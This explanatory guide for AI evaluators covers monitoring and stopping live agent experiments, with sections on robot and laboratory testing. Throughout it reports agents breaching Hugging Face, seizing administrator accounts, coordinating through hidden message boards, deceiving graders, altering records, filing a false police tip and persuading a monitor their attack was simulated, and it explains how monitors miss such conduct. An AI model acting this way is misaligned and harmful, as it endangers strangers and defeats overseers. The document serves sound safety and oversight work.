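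An agent also needs permission to stop and a working way to do it. When Anthropic gave its research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but its harness blocked the attempt, and the model tried to abort seven more times during the run.

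### What one transcript can show

A transcript, the full record of a run, can prove that a model is capable of an action in a particular setting, but it gives very little evidence of how often the model would repeat it.

In replays of up to ten actions from the point where Anthropic's research model had stopped its attack, it stopped again only 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might therefore wrongly conclude that the model stops once it knows a target is real. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of a stop within 100 actions would be about 43%. If the decisions depend on each other, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

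The same caution applies to a rehearsal. If the agent stays on the museum's website in one trial run, that shows the set-up works, but the agent could still leave the site in any of the next 25 runs.

### A checklist for the museum experiment

This checklist is for 25 live runs with a museum that has agreed to take part. Its last row follows Singh and colleagues, who count a record of the remaining risks as part of the sandbox.

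| Item | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Consent | The museum has agreed to up to 25 enquiries and knows whom to ring about a problem |
| Virtual machine | A known solution finishes inside it within the time limit |
| Network | A test from inside, on the same day, reaches the museum's site and the form's host but not the evaluator's own unlisted server |
| Permitted services | Someone has written down what an agent could do at each address, and the model provider's own web tools are off |
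| Credentials | The virtual machine holds no passwords or keys, and each run has its own test account |
| Submissions | Only the contact form accepts them, with a limit of one per run and two a day across all runs |
| Money | The agent has no means of payment |
| Approval | A reviewer is on duty, sees the exact text, and has caught the planted faulty drafts |
| Solvable task | A person has completed the task through the same limits, up to Submit |
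| Names | A search that day found no real school, teacher or address with the same or a similar name |
| Scope | The prompt gives the limits as instructions, and the harness repeats them before each submission |
| Agent's way out | The agent's command for giving up has ended a trial run |
| Stop control | A person has stopped a trial run midway, and the waiting form did not go out |
| Changes | The team repeats these checks after any change to the model, harness, prompt or permitted list |
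| Remaining risks | The person who approved the experiment has read a list of the harms that no layer prevents |

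## Monitoring a run and stopping it in time

Limits don't remove every risk from a live experiment. An agent allowed to submit the museum's contact form can put a false statement in it, and the network control will let the form through because the museum's site is on the permitted list. A monitor can catch some of what the limits miss. Whether monitoring makes up for the risk of the extra access depends as much on the response to an alert as on the quality of the monitor.

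### Noticing, timing and stopping

The estimate of expected harm used one number, d, for the chance that the evaluator stops a harmful action in time. It is the product of three chances:

d = P(noticed) × P(in time, if noticed) × P(stopped, if noticed in time)

Suppose a monitor notices 90% of harmful actions, 80% of its warnings come before the harm, and staff act on 95% of those. Then d, the share of harmful actions that are stopped, is about 68%, and almost a third still happen. Raising detection to 99% raises d only to about 75%. A d of 97%, the level at which 300 clean runs could justify another 300, requires all three rates to be about 99%.

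Monitoring and stopping failed at different points in the incidents of 2026. AISI got its warning late but then stopped its agents quickly. OpenAI got a warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue, so a better detector would not have helped it in June. Anthropic didn't notice the false police tip for ten weeks, and a faster stop control would not have helped the Philadelphia police.

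An experiment's design can sometimes guarantee one of the three. If the harness holds the museum's form until a person approves it, a warning about the form can't come too late. Nobody can hold every action an agent takes on the open internet this way, so the agent's evaluator has to estimate all three chances.

### How long detection took

| Case | Activity began | Alert or discovery | What ended the activity |
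|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July, linked to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | The intrusion was over by 13 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | It was a single submission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | The agent used up its token budget |

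At AISI, security software flagged unusual data transfers from a testing system on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its malicious contribution to a public software project. The response took an hour, which is fast, but the activity had started up to three days earlier. Willison reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious run, which includes a stranger's public warning about the malware, posted while the agent was still active. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and AISI is now introducing a monitor built to watch the evaluation itself.

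OpenAI had more warnings. It reports that around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The 27 June alert didn't stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

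OpenAI reports no alert triggered by the intrusion itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July was for agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI found login details for Hugging Face, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the discovery might have taken longer.

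The police tip took longest of the three July cases. The Pulse of NH reports that the agent submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic then ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Before then, the only automatic protection known to have worked was the recipient's spam filter.

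### Blocking, alerts and offline review

A monitor can block an action before the harness carries it out, alert a person while the run continues, or read the record afterwards.

| Method | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | The harmful action itself | Wrong blocks disrupt harmless runs |
| Alert to a person | Later actions in the same run | The agent may keep acting until someone responds |
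| Offline review | Similar actions in later runs | The harm has already happened |

Evaluators can combine blocking an action, ending the task and alerting a person. In August, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to do all three when it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to probe or escape a test environment. This is a strong response to a narrow set of problems. A false tip sent through a page that the agent had permission to visit might not fit any of the classifier's categories.

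Before these changes, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records after the runs had ended. Sampling is good at catching common faults but often misses rare ones. If an evaluator reviews a random 5% of runs and recognises every incident in them, the chance of missing all seven runs involved in Anthropic's four security incidents is still about 70% (0.95⁷).

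Offline review protects people better when the experiment is slow. The museum experiment has two submissions a day, so someone who reads both logs each evening can stop a repeated mistake after at most two enquiries. If 200 agents run at once, all of them could make the same mistake before anyone reads the logs. An evaluator who has only offline review should therefore run small batches and read all the logs from each batch before starting the next.

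### Actions, network traffic and written reasoning

When outside partners test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, Anthropic asks them to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor can be a set of rules or another model, but it must have the scope of the exercise to distinguish the intended target from a stranger's server.

The record of actions contains the exact command or message, so a monitor can judge an action before it takes effect. On the museum task, the monitor could compare the phone number in the form with the one the teacher supplied. A long series of steps that each look harmless is harder to judge. Opening an email account and joining a software project are both ordinary, and only the later steps show why the agent did them.

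Network monitoring works outside the sandbox and doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it is doing. It can reveal an unexpected destination, an unusual volume of data or a scan of many machines. AISI's alert and OpenAI's alert of 27 June both came from network monitoring. But it usually shows much less of the content. For example, an enquiry with an invented phone number would produce almost the same traffic as one with the right number.

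Written reasoning is a valuable source of warnings because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. But agents don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and some of what they write is wrong. Anthropic tries not to train on the reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

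Until the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated much of this monitoring on their employees' coding agents. OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning had focused less on research workloads, and Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Yet the companies had deliberately switched off the safeguards in evaluations.

### How monitors did on past incidents

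OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, a separate check that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

Anthropic published more detailed results for the three incidents it had examined in depth. One test used auto mode, a Claude Code feature that checks each proposed action before it happens. If auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. Another test used an offline monitor that Anthropic built mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the record, and a second filter checks what Opus flags.

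| Agent in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning shown, about 50% without it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the agent described the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The chance of stopping an attack depends on what the model does after a block as well as on the blocking rate. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block with a similar action, which auto mode blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, although it kept gathering information. The research model also rarely persisted after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that Anthropic doesn't assume it would have prevented the harm.

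Anthropic suggests that the 7% may be low because the run closely resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block activity intended as part of the exercise. If that explanation is right, evaluators should tell a monitor which machines the agent may attack, because general permission to hack also covers machines that are off limits.

The offline results are more worrying because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated, and treated the attack as permitted. The same actions looked much more suspicious without that explanation. But hiding the reasoning would probably have made the monitor miss the research model, whose actions and their results did not trigger any flags. An evaluator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either version. This would cost about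 twice as much and produce more false alarms, but the evaluator wouldn't have to guess in advance which kind of agent is in the test.

Anthropic also tested the filters from its released products on the agent's actions alone, without the instructions that describe an attack exercise. In every incident, each filter flagged more than 40% of the agent's turns, many of them before the agent reached the internet, and a single flag would have ended the session. Anthropic doesn't use these filters or auto mode in its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much of the intended work.

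### Why tests in hindsight flatter a monitor

Catching an attack in a record already known to contain one is an easy test for a monitor. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them after those incidents to catch that kind of behaviour. The results for auto mode and the product filters are better evidence, because Anthropic had designed them for other purposes.

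The test probably also overstates how well the monitor works, because Anthropic can only use incidents that somebody has found, and those are likely easier to detect than the ones everybody missed. Three incidents are too few to establish a detection rate.

If a block is tested on a recorded run, the rest of the record no longer shows what would have happened, because the agent might have stopped there or found another way to do the same harm. Anthropic's replays partly address this, but Anthropic says it didn't do enough of them to learn how often Mythos 5 would have got around a block.

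The biggest assumption in OpenAI's estimate is that the person on call will decide to end the test. A day is plenty of time to do that, but OpenAI had two weeks in June. An alert that arrives a day early has no effect if people make the same kind of decision again.

A fairer test would use new runs. One person would plant harmless imitations of harmful actions in some of them, such as a message to an invented museum, without telling the staff on duty. The evaluator would then measure how many of these imitations the monitor flags, how long each flag takes to reach a person, and whether that person stops the run. These measurements correspond to the three chances in d. The test should also include many ordinary runs, because a detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

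### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a batch of runs contains 100,000 actions, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones (99,990 × 0.01), so only about one alert in 112 will be for a harmful action.

Harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones, even though the monitor's figures sound good. Checking all of the roughly 1,000 alerts would take about 50 hours at three minutes each. Someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss all the harm.

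Automatically ending a run at the first flag would stop many harmless runs. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and false alarms are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Runs of 2,000 actions would almost never finish.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. Suppose another monitor examines each flagged action and passes on 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About eight true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so roughly one alert in seven is real, and checking them takes about three hours. However, overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. The example assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but two copies of the same model reading the same record would probably make many of the same ones.

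Anthropic's search of 481 million records also had two stages. The first selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. A person reading one record a minute around the clock would have needed more than 17 years to get through them, so a review of that size depends almost entirely on the quality of the automated second stage.

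Evaluators can also count alarms per run. Suppose the 100,000 actions come from 500 runs of 200 actions each, and all 10 harmful actions are in one run. Harmless runs will average about two false alarms each, while the harmful run will have about eleven alarms in total. If someone checks only runs with at least seven alarms, they will usually find the harmful run along with two or three harmless ones. But by the seventh alarm, most of the harm may already have happened. This method works very well for reviewing finished runs but is much less useful for stopping an agent whose first harmful action does serious damage.

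As a compromise, auto mode in ordinary use asks the user a question after three denied actions in a row. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 1%, the chance of three in a row starting at any given action is one in a million. The same calculation gives about 29% for Mythos 5's 66% blocking rate and about one in 2,900 for the research model's 7%. The rule therefore rarely interrupts harmless work, but it also rarely triggers during an attack if the monitor misses most of it. In a test that nobody is watching, three denials in a row should pause the run, because there is no user to answer the question.

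### Pausing before deciding

If an alert pauses a run instead of ending it, a false alarm only delays the run. With the 58 alerts left after the second check, a limit of 30 minutes on each decision would add at most 29 hours of waiting in total, spread over many runs that can wait at the same time. That delay is worth accepting in an experiment that could harm strangers.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. Under OpenAI's pause rule, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they must pause the activity. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, the responders could let the test continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

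If OpenAI meets both limits exactly, an agent can still act for about an hour before the pause. The intrusion at Hugging Face went from running commands on one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a pause after an hour would have prevented much of it. The same pause would have done little about the malicious software that Mythos 5 published, which did its damage in less than an hour. When an agent has live access, the harness should pause the run as soon as a severe alert appears, before people investigate.

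Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule. OpenAI is defining which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restarting a test requires as much care as pausing it. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests before the people in charge had understood the message board.

Stopping one run may leave others going. After identifying the incident, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent, at once. An evaluator with only a few runs can manage with a list of them and a single command that stops them all, provided someone has tested it beforehand.

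The effects of a run can also outlast it. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used it to regain administrator control. The next day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A stop procedure should therefore include cancelling the run's login details, removing anything it published and checking what the next run could find.

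### What monitoring can't fix

If an action can't be undone and the only available monitor reviews actions after they happen, the evaluator should treat d as zero for that action and either require approval before it runs or remove it from the experiment.

Agents can also mislead monitors, sometimes without trying to. The offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings was also a Claude model. Seeing the agent's written reasoning may have contributed more to the error than belonging to the same model family, since the flag rate rose sharply when the reasoning was removed. Still, a monitor from another developer, or a simple rule about permitted addresses, is less likely to share the agent's mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found altered records at OpenAI, which is a good reason to keep at least one log where the agent can't reach it.

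Staff can understandably dismiss a correct alert, particularly after hundreds of false ones. Similarly, when Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments that rewarded cheating, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In a live test, the person who dismisses a severe alert could write down the harmless explanation and have someone outside the experiment agree to it, because a researcher waiting for results has a reason to find the explanation convincing.

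Monitoring can make a test less realistic. An agent that reads "blocked because this target is outside the exercise" learns that something is checking its actions, and it may behave better for the rest of the run. In a propensity test, this can hide the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Ending the run instead of blocking the action avoids the hint, but the evaluator then cannot see what the agent would have done next. The problem is smaller when the released product will have the same monitor, because the agent will then face blocks in real use too.

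If a monitor ends training attempts and the agent loses reward as a result, the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the forbidden action. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid encouraging this.

Evaluators should also report runs that the monitor stops as a separate category. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task, 50 succeed, 30 fail and the monitor stops 20. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, while leaving them out gives 62.5%. If all 20 had gone on to succeed, the rate would have been 70%. The evaluator should report the range from 50% to 70% and the reason for each stop, because the stopped agents may be the most capable ones in the test.

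## Experiments with robots, laboratories and other machines

OpenAI's pause rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, but an agent that controls a machine can hurt someone in the first second. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it did any damage. A monitor that checked the program would have missed the error unless it also had the table's location.

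After each run of a physical experiment, someone has to reset it by hand, for example by putting a ball back, mopping up a spill or preparing a new sample. An injury may be permanent. Runs on one machine also have to happen one after another. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several simulated robots and a real one, but could include only a few trials on the real one for this reason.

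Hardware failures can also distort a model's score. In RoboHarm, a test of models controlling real robot arms, 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Robocurve, the company that ran the test, counted 22 of these as failed attempts. Excluding the overheated trials raises the share of attempts that GPT-6 Astra completed from 61.9% to 64.5%.

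### Five stages of physical testing

Engineers usually test a machine in stages, each with more real parts than the last. They call the machine or process being controlled the "plant", even if it is a single robot.

| Stage | What is real | What a good result supports | Who can get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The agent's decisions | The agent chooses well in the modelled world | Nobody |
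| Real controller, simulated plant | The controller, its software and its timing | The controller responds correctly and in time | Nobody, if it moves nothing |
| Fenced rig | The machine and its materials | The machine does the task in this set-up | Anyone inside the fence |
| Supervised site | The workplace and the people in it | The task works with someone ready to stop it | Staff and visitors |
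| Open operation | Everything | How often harm occurs in ordinary use | Anyone nearby |

In the second stage, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop, the real controller receives simulated sensor readings, and its commands go to a computer that calculates what the machine would have done. This is a cheap way to find out whether a controller responds too late. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes many simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulator used an idealised gripper and a perfectly regular clock.

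One experiment can mix stages. Singh and colleagues also describe a warehouse robot whose real controller works with a simulated warehouse while a real gripper handles a load inside a guarded cell. Instruments record the forces and the time of each command, and a safety relay trips if the contact force gets too high. Nobody stands in the cell, so contact with a person remains an untested risk. The recorded contact forces are also hard to interpret if the team loses the gripper's calibration file.

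Some experiments should only be run in simulation. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) had models deliver a package with a simulated armed robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A model might behave differently with a real gun and a real protester, but testing that would be irresponsible.

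### What a simulator leaves out

Berman and colleagues measured one gap between simulated and real robots. They had language models control the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, and paused the simulation while the model worked out each command. A real robot would need about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With these pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 kept the simulated robot balanced, but a real one would probably have fallen over before the second command arrived.

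The researchers paused the simulator to see how well the models could do if speed were no obstacle. Pausing makes less difference for an arm bolted to a bench, which can wait for its next command without falling over. A model can also write a control program in advance, or send directions to a separate neural network already trained to control walking.

The model's tools matter as much as its speed. One tool let the model select a point in the camera image and find out what object was there and how far away it was. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten simulated kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. Tests without such tools can badly underestimate what a model could do in a finished robot.

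Simulators also leave out objects that nobody thought to model. When the researchers asked Grok 4.1 Fast to walk a real robot to a table, the model saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to one side, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers intervened.

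A good simulator can still predict a failure. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models had to make a drone find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, split the job into five parts and simulated each one. It compared the models with programs its staff had written with the help of coding agents. In its best simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched those programs on four parts but reached only about 47% of their score on the fifth, which was to build a 3D model of the office from video. On the real drone, it followed a person better than the staff's program did but also flew at a wall it mistook for a doorway. Both results fit the simulation. However, the drone flew slowly in a single office, so the agreement might not hold outdoors or in a crowd.

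### How far a machine moves before it stops

An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre during a half-second delay, and it then needs room to brake:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the arm slows by 2 metres per second every second, braking adds another 0.25 metres. The table uses that deceleration and assumes a delay of 0.05 seconds for the relay and 0.5 seconds for the person. For the model, it uses the delay that Berman and colleagues measured.

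| What stops the arm | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety relay | 0.05 s | 0.30 m | 0.03 m |
| Attentive person with a hand on the button | 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.14 m |
| Language model | 2.5–5 s | 2.75–5.25 m | 0.64–1.27 m |

A language model therefore reacts too slowly to stop a fast arm in time, and a person is barely quick enough. Slowing the arm helps far more than making either react faster. The lower speed in the table, 0.25 metres per second, is also the international standard's limit for operating industrial robots manually at reduced speed.

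The most reliable protections don't depend on what the agent decides. The motor's own electronics can limit its speed and force. An interlock cuts the machine's power unless some condition holds, such as the gate in the fence being closed. An emergency stop should have its own wiring, so it works even if the agent's computer has crashed. A controller can also reject any command that isn't on a permitted list, or any value outside a set range. If Anthropic's robot dog had accepted no more than one metre of travel per command, it would have stopped about four metres earlier.

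These limits can also affect what a test measures. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on a small wheeled robot, at first limited each movement to four metres. The models were so bad at breaking a long route into short pieces that they never reached the later parts of the task. The researchers then removed the limit from every task except one that specifically tested route planning.

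Cutting the power isn't always safe. A drone without power falls, and a chemical reaction that gives off heat may need continued cooling. A robot arm that stops in place may keep someone's hand trapped. The evaluator has to work out a safe state for each machine, then trigger it while the machine is moving at full speed and measure how far the machine travels after the trigger. The test can use a cardboard box in place of a person.

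Limits on movement also don't protect against dangerous materials. One RoboHarm task was to pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup, which a robot arm can do slowly and gently. The only dependable protection is to keep one of the two chemicals out of the arm's reach.

### From Coscientist to the Model Hardware Standard

Laboratory agents built on language models date back to Coscientist, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain words. The system searched the web for reaction conditions, read the manual of a liquid-handling robot and wrote the code to run the robot. It carried out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, and chemical analysis found the intended product of each. When its code used the wrong name for a heating command,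 the system looked up the right one and tried again.

People still carried the sample plates between instruments. This meant that a human looked at every plate before the next step, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

Newer systems have started to remove that step. Anthropic has opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to operate physical devices. It began developing the standard with the Janelia Research Campus. Each device gets a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a machine. The driver accepts simple commands to read or set a value, such as a temperature. It also produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on an arm's speed and angles as examples.

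Several laboratories have given AI agents access to physical machines. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible software, and ran dose-response experiments about three times as fast as before. At the University of Washington, a robotic arm hands plates to a liquid handler without a person's help. QuEra, a maker of quantum computers, had an agent develop a controller for lasers that sometimes drift off their exact frequency. The controller restores the frequency without help 99.3% of the time, so if a laser drifted ten times a day, someone would have to step in about once every two weeks. Laser control is a good first task for an agent that works with physical machines, because a failure wastes time but probably hurts nobody.

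At Genentech, a biotechnology company, researchers had to explain to Claude that some errors came from foam in the protein samples, not a software bug. An agent that makes this mistake could keep rerunning the same step and use up an irreplaceable sample. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

For work that is too fast for the model, the agent can write a script that the devices run on their own. Claude aligned a laser this way. It made small adjustments, watched the effect through a camera, and then wrote a script that did the whole job as one command. This largely solves the problem of slow responses, but the agent can't step in if something goes wrong while the script is running.

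The limits in the driver therefore have to be right. Users can describe their equipment in plain language or let an agent interview them about it, so a wrong answer could become a wrong limit. Someone should compare the file with the manufacturer's manual, then send a command slightly above each limit to confirm that the device refuses it. The device should have nothing in its path during the first test. The laboratory still needs its relays and emergency stops because the driver is only software.

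Anthropic plans to build safety evaluations with its partners and publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source. Its examples so far are about speed and reliability, so they provide little evidence of how often the limits prevent accidents. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027.

### A shop and a robot dog

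An agent can also act on the physical world through people. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

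Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent, Claudius, had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare, and the business added shops in New York and London. But Claudius nearly agreed to an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a security guard job below California's minimum wage.

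Colleagues pointed out both mistakes before they had any consequences. The company had also not given the agent access to the payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. Both protections depended on the setting, so a shop elsewhere might have neither. Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run the same tests in their newsroom, to see how the agent handled people Anthropic didn't control.

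Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. At one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, the controls are much looser. The journalist Tom Ryan reports that the agent Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and a phone number. It hired human staff and watches them through the store's cameras. It also bought too much stock, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

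A surplus of candles costs little, but the store also has a three-year lease that nobody can undo. Its employees have more at stake than Claudius's customers did, because an error in their pay or shifts affects their livelihood. An evaluator testing an agent as a manager should guarantee the staff's wages and give them a human to complain to.

In the original robot-dog experiment, the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the team without it finished six. The experiment involved only two teams and one day, so it was weak evidence of how much Claude helped. In a sequel, reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 work without a team. Over three trials, it took an average of under ten minutes to complete the four tasks that both teams had managed. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude three hours and the other team six hours. Opus 4.7 still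 couldn't fetch the ball, because it pushed the ball too clumsily.

A researcher approved the agent's commands during these trials. The model wrote about 1,000 lines of code and took only 12 minutes in total for the five tasks it completed. If it wrote that much code in one trial, the researcher would have had to read more than 80 lines a minute. Nobody can check code properly at that speed, so the approval was probably a much weaker safeguard than a fence around the robot would have been.

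### Robots in the home

Homes are harder for robots than laboratories because their layout keeps changing and the people in them are not experts. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots from camera images and instructions, points out that current models still tend to memorise familiar scenes. A robot can therefore do well in a test kitchen and then, in a different kitchen, do something that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

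Butter-Bench tested six models on delivery tasks with the wheeled robot. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, compared with 95% for people who steered the same robot remotely. None of the models noticed when the person they were looking for had moved. One drove the robot down some stairs until the researchers explained that it had wheels. Another time, a model trying to warn people about stairs moved closer to photograph the stairs and drove off the edge. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the last accident shows that a model can cause an accident through bad steering even when it is trying to keep people safe.

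Newer tests compare models' behavior in conversation with their behavior when controlling a robot. In *SayDo*, the rate of hazardous actions across six models rose from 14% in a chat about an imagined robot to 47% with a simulated one, and from 2% to 80% for the worst-affected model. Much of the increase came from models with downloadable weights. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five Claude models. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions of six everyday situations, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled a simulated robot. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower.

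The two studies suggest different causes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues blame the models' poor understanding of their surroundings, so better vision might solve much of the problem. But in *SayDo*, the models had identified the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. Better vision wouldn't help in those cases. A controller that pauses whenever the model's output mentions a hazard might help, although it would also interrupt some harmless work. The studies used different models and tasks, and both causes may be real.

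RoboHarm asked three models controlling real robot arms to do five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a screwdriver into a toaster. It gave each model each task 20 times. Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task every time but never refused the other four. GPT-6 Astra refused twice in 100 trials and completed the task in 60. MolmoAct2 completed the task in six trials, but it can't refuse in words, so its low score reflects a lack of skill.

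Each instruction had only one wording, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. The doll task was also the only one that named a violent act or had a human-like target, so the results don't show which of the two made Fable refuse. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on four of RoboHarm's tasks, also with real robot arms, and found a similar pattern. No model refused the fire-risk tasks more than 5% of the time.

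Such a test doesn't need real danger. A can on a burner looks the same even if it is empty and the gas is off. The evaluator can let the model start the task, record that it tried, and stop the arm.

### Simulated and small-scale plants

Industrial control systems are computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors in factories, power stations and waterworks. An evaluator can't responsibly use a working plant to test whether an agent could attack such a system.

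AISI tests whether AI agents can complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (AISI, 2026) reports that the best models released by February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and that none got past the third. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the result is already out of date. It could also overstate what the tested models could do at a real site, because the simulated one has no defenders who might notice the agent and shut it out.

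Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small but real plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It cleans about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, using ordinary industrial controllers, pumps and tanks. Researchers can attack it and observe the effects on the water, which no simulator is guaranteed to reproduce accurately. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

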